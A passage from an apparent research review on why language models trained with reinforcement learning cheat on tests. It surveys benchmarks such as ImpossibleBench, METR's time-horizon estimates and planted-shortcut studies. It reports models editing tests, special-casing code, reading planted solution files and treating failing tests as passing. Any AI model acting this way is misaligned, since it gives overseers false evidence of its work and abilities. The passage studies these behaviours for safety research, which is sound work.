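A penalty doesn't guarantee the ideal mix either. Dymetman gives an example with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence passes if its first and last symbols match. The trained model's choice of each symbol can depend only on the one before, so it cannot reproduce the conditioned distribution. It puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 when β is 0.2, because it can produce these by repeating the previous symbol, and 97% on 000 alone when β is 0.1. The conditioned base model would give the other six passing sequences a total of about 49%.

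Dymetman's explanation is that a network can learn one passing output much more easily than the right proportions of all of them, and that a small β gives any gain in the pass rate more weight than closeness to the base model. He presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to maximising average reward itself, and notes that it persists even when developers tune the penalty carefully. Hubinger and colleagues add that, in practice, an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at the same divergence.

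Developers can also aim for the conditioned distribution directly. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses the base model with its wrong answers filtered out as the training target. On a benchmark of formal mathematical proofs, this method solved a wider range of problems than earlier methods when allowed many attempts. Proof checkers are hard to fool, but if programs could pass the tests by cheating, the same target would also keep those passes, in proportion to their probability under the base model.

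Current training is at best a rough form of conditioning. It tends to make the most common way of passing even more common than conditioning would, and it usually misses ways of passing that are too rare to sample.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

The clearest evidence about models cheating to pass tests comes from tasks that can't be passed honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes 349 real software repairs and 103 hard programming puzzles and alters their tests to contradict the written instructions. One version of each task changes a single expected answer, and the other adds a test that conflicts with an existing one. The researchers told the models to follow the written instructions, not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. A model could therefore pass only by breaking the instructions.

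OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the repairs with one changed answer and 54% of those with conflicting tests, but only 2.9% of the puzzles with one changed answer. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others also wrote code that handled the tested cases specially or behaved differently from one call to the next.

Every pass on this benchmark is dishonest by design, so the pass rate measures how often a trained model takes a shortcut that works, which is the shortcut's prior times its reliability. The 54% pass rate counts all runs, including failures, so the shortcut isn't rare even without conditioning on success. Selection during training may have made it common, but the benchmark can't show that because it doesn't compare the models with their base versions.

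The cheating rate also depends heavily on the situation. On the puzzles with conflicting tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under the loosest wording of the instructions to 1% under the strictest, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. The wording did not significantly affect the models' performance on the original puzzles. On the repairs with conflicting tests, letting models end the task and ask for a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, though the models also did worse on the original tasks.

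Palisade Research used a similar idea in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), where it had language models try to beat a strong chess engine. According to Roth, Samanta and colleagues, in a paper discussed below, the researchers gave the agent access to the full codebase and used a language model to evaluate its runs. If the engine is far stronger than the player, honest wins are so rare that nearly every win must come from getting round the rules. As in *ImpossibleBench*, the share of wins that are dishonest is then not very informative, and how often the agent tries to cheat is a better measure.

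### One model, three estimates

When honest success is difficult but possible, cheating can make a model's ability hard to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited faults in the evaluation or used a strategy the task disallowed.

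| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The first figure comes from METR's standard method, but METR considers none of the three figures robust. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It also believes the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect the rate of cheating.

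Excluding the cheating runs left no data for several long tasks that would have been informative. One would expect this if cheating replaces honest work where honest success is hardest. But the excluded runs were attempts, and some may have failed. METR doesn't report in its post how the dishonest share of successes changes with task length.

### Does cheating rise with difficulty?

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in three puzzles, such as a file containing the solution, and set each puzzle at five levels of difficulty. For example, they cut the number of guesses in the word game Wordle from six to two and raised the number of disks in Tower of Hanoi from three to seven. Five models played each version ten times, and in most cases they used the shortcuts more often as the puzzle got harder.

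This study counts the runs in which a model used a shortcut, whether or not it won. That rate could rise without changing the dishonest share of wins if models often read the solution file but failed to use it. The dishonest share could also rise while the shortcut rate stayed constant, if honest wins became rarer.

Models also used the shortcut less as Roth and colleagues made it harder to reach, by hiding the Wordle solution deeper among other files and finally encrypting it. Two of the five models used the solution every time when the prompt gave its location and never when they had to look for it.

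Zhong and colleagues found the opposite pattern on impossible tasks, where models cheated more often on impossible versions of easier repairs. They suggest that an agent needs time to understand a complicated codebase before it can cheat in it. A harder task can therefore make both cheating and honest work less likely to succeed.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) measures the rate of cheating among samples that pass the visible tests, which is closer to the quantity that conditioning predicts. After reinforcement learning, the highest rate on a set of LeetCode programming problems was 14%, and two other models levelled off at 10%. Every model had a higher rate on HumanEval, an easier set. The paper attributes this difference to cheating also being harder to carry out on harder problems. However, this compares two different sets of problems, not difficulty levels of one task with an equally easy shortcut.

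Other results are mixed. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models on 20 tasks and found that more of the models tended to attempt cheating on tasks at the edge of their ability. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that models which solved more problems generally cheated less, but could not rule out that cheating had moved to harder tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and judges classified 57.1% of submissions as cheating. The rate was only 16.3% on a task whose data contained nothing to learn, but the judges were told not to count reading the test answers as cheating unless the final submission exploited them, which lowers that figure.

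### Other reasons for a shortcut to spread

An agent that can act many times can find a shortcut by reading the files, trying something, seeing it fail and trying something else. When independent samples are filtered, no sample learns from another's failure, so a shortcut has to turn up by chance. In Roth and colleagues' experiments with ten Wordle games in a row, models often took several games to first use the hidden solution, and after that they almost always used it again. Zhong and colleagues found that letting models submit repeatedly, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate on repairs with conflicting tests from 33% to 38%.

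Training can also carry a shortcut from one task to another, because a single network handles all the tasks. Suppose each of 1,000 training tasks needs its own honest solution, while one shortcut passes them all. Training then reinforces the shortcut on every task where it appears, and the network may start using it on easy tasks that it could have solved honestly. In the derivation above, which conditions on each task separately, the shortcut would have stayed rare on the easy tasks.

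In *Countdown-Code*, cheating began when the true reward, which tracks honest success, levelled off or fell. This timing is consistent with both conditioning and a search for reward. Under conditioning, dishonest passes make up a larger share of all passes when honest ones are rare. A search for reward shifts to shortcuts when honest methods stop improving.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on a model's internal activity during a run. They used everyday stories that contained no cheating to identify a pattern of activity that grows stronger as failures accumulate. On very hard or impossible coding tasks, this pattern strengthened over the turns before a model cheated. In Qwen3.6-27B, partly removing the pattern reduced cheating, and removing more of it made the model treat failing tests as passing.

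This suggests that the model responds to its own failures, whereas the simple picture assumes that it draws each answer independently. The evidence varies between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern distinguished cheating runs from honest successes but not from honest failures, so it might reflect failure in general in that model. The finding also doesn't rule out conditioning during training, which could have produced a tendency to cheat after repeated failure. Roth and colleagues found that telling models their existence depended on winning had little effect, and that Claude and Gemini models cheated less under such pressure.

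### What a clean test would compare

A clean test would use one base model and one kind of task at several levels of difficulty, with a shortcut that is equally easy at every level. Answers that use the shortcut could pass a visible check but not a hidden one. *Countdown-Code* already separates visible passes from true reward in this way. The experimenters would draw many single answers from the base model at each level, without feedback, and count how many pass both checks and how many pass only the visible one.

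If the base model produces 100 honest passes for every dishonest one, conditioning on passing predicts the same odds after training, however high the pass rate rises. If half of the trained model's passes are dishonest, something other than conditioning has shifted the odds a hundredfold. Base model samples filtered to keep only passes would serve as a control, since their odds should match the base model's apart from sampling error.

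The experimenters could then train separate copies with and without the KL penalty and compare the odds at each level. Training a copy only on easy levels would show whether the dishonest share rises on hard tasks without any reward for cheating on them, and training another only on hard levels would show whether a shortcut learned there spreads to easy ones. Running the trained models with and without feedback would distinguish habits formed in training from searches made during a run.

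Sampling takes most of the compute. If the base model uses the shortcut successfully once in 10,000 answers, the experimenters need about a million answers per level to see it 100 times. The most useful levels are those around the crossover point, where honest passes range from ten times as common as dishonest ones to one-tenth as common.
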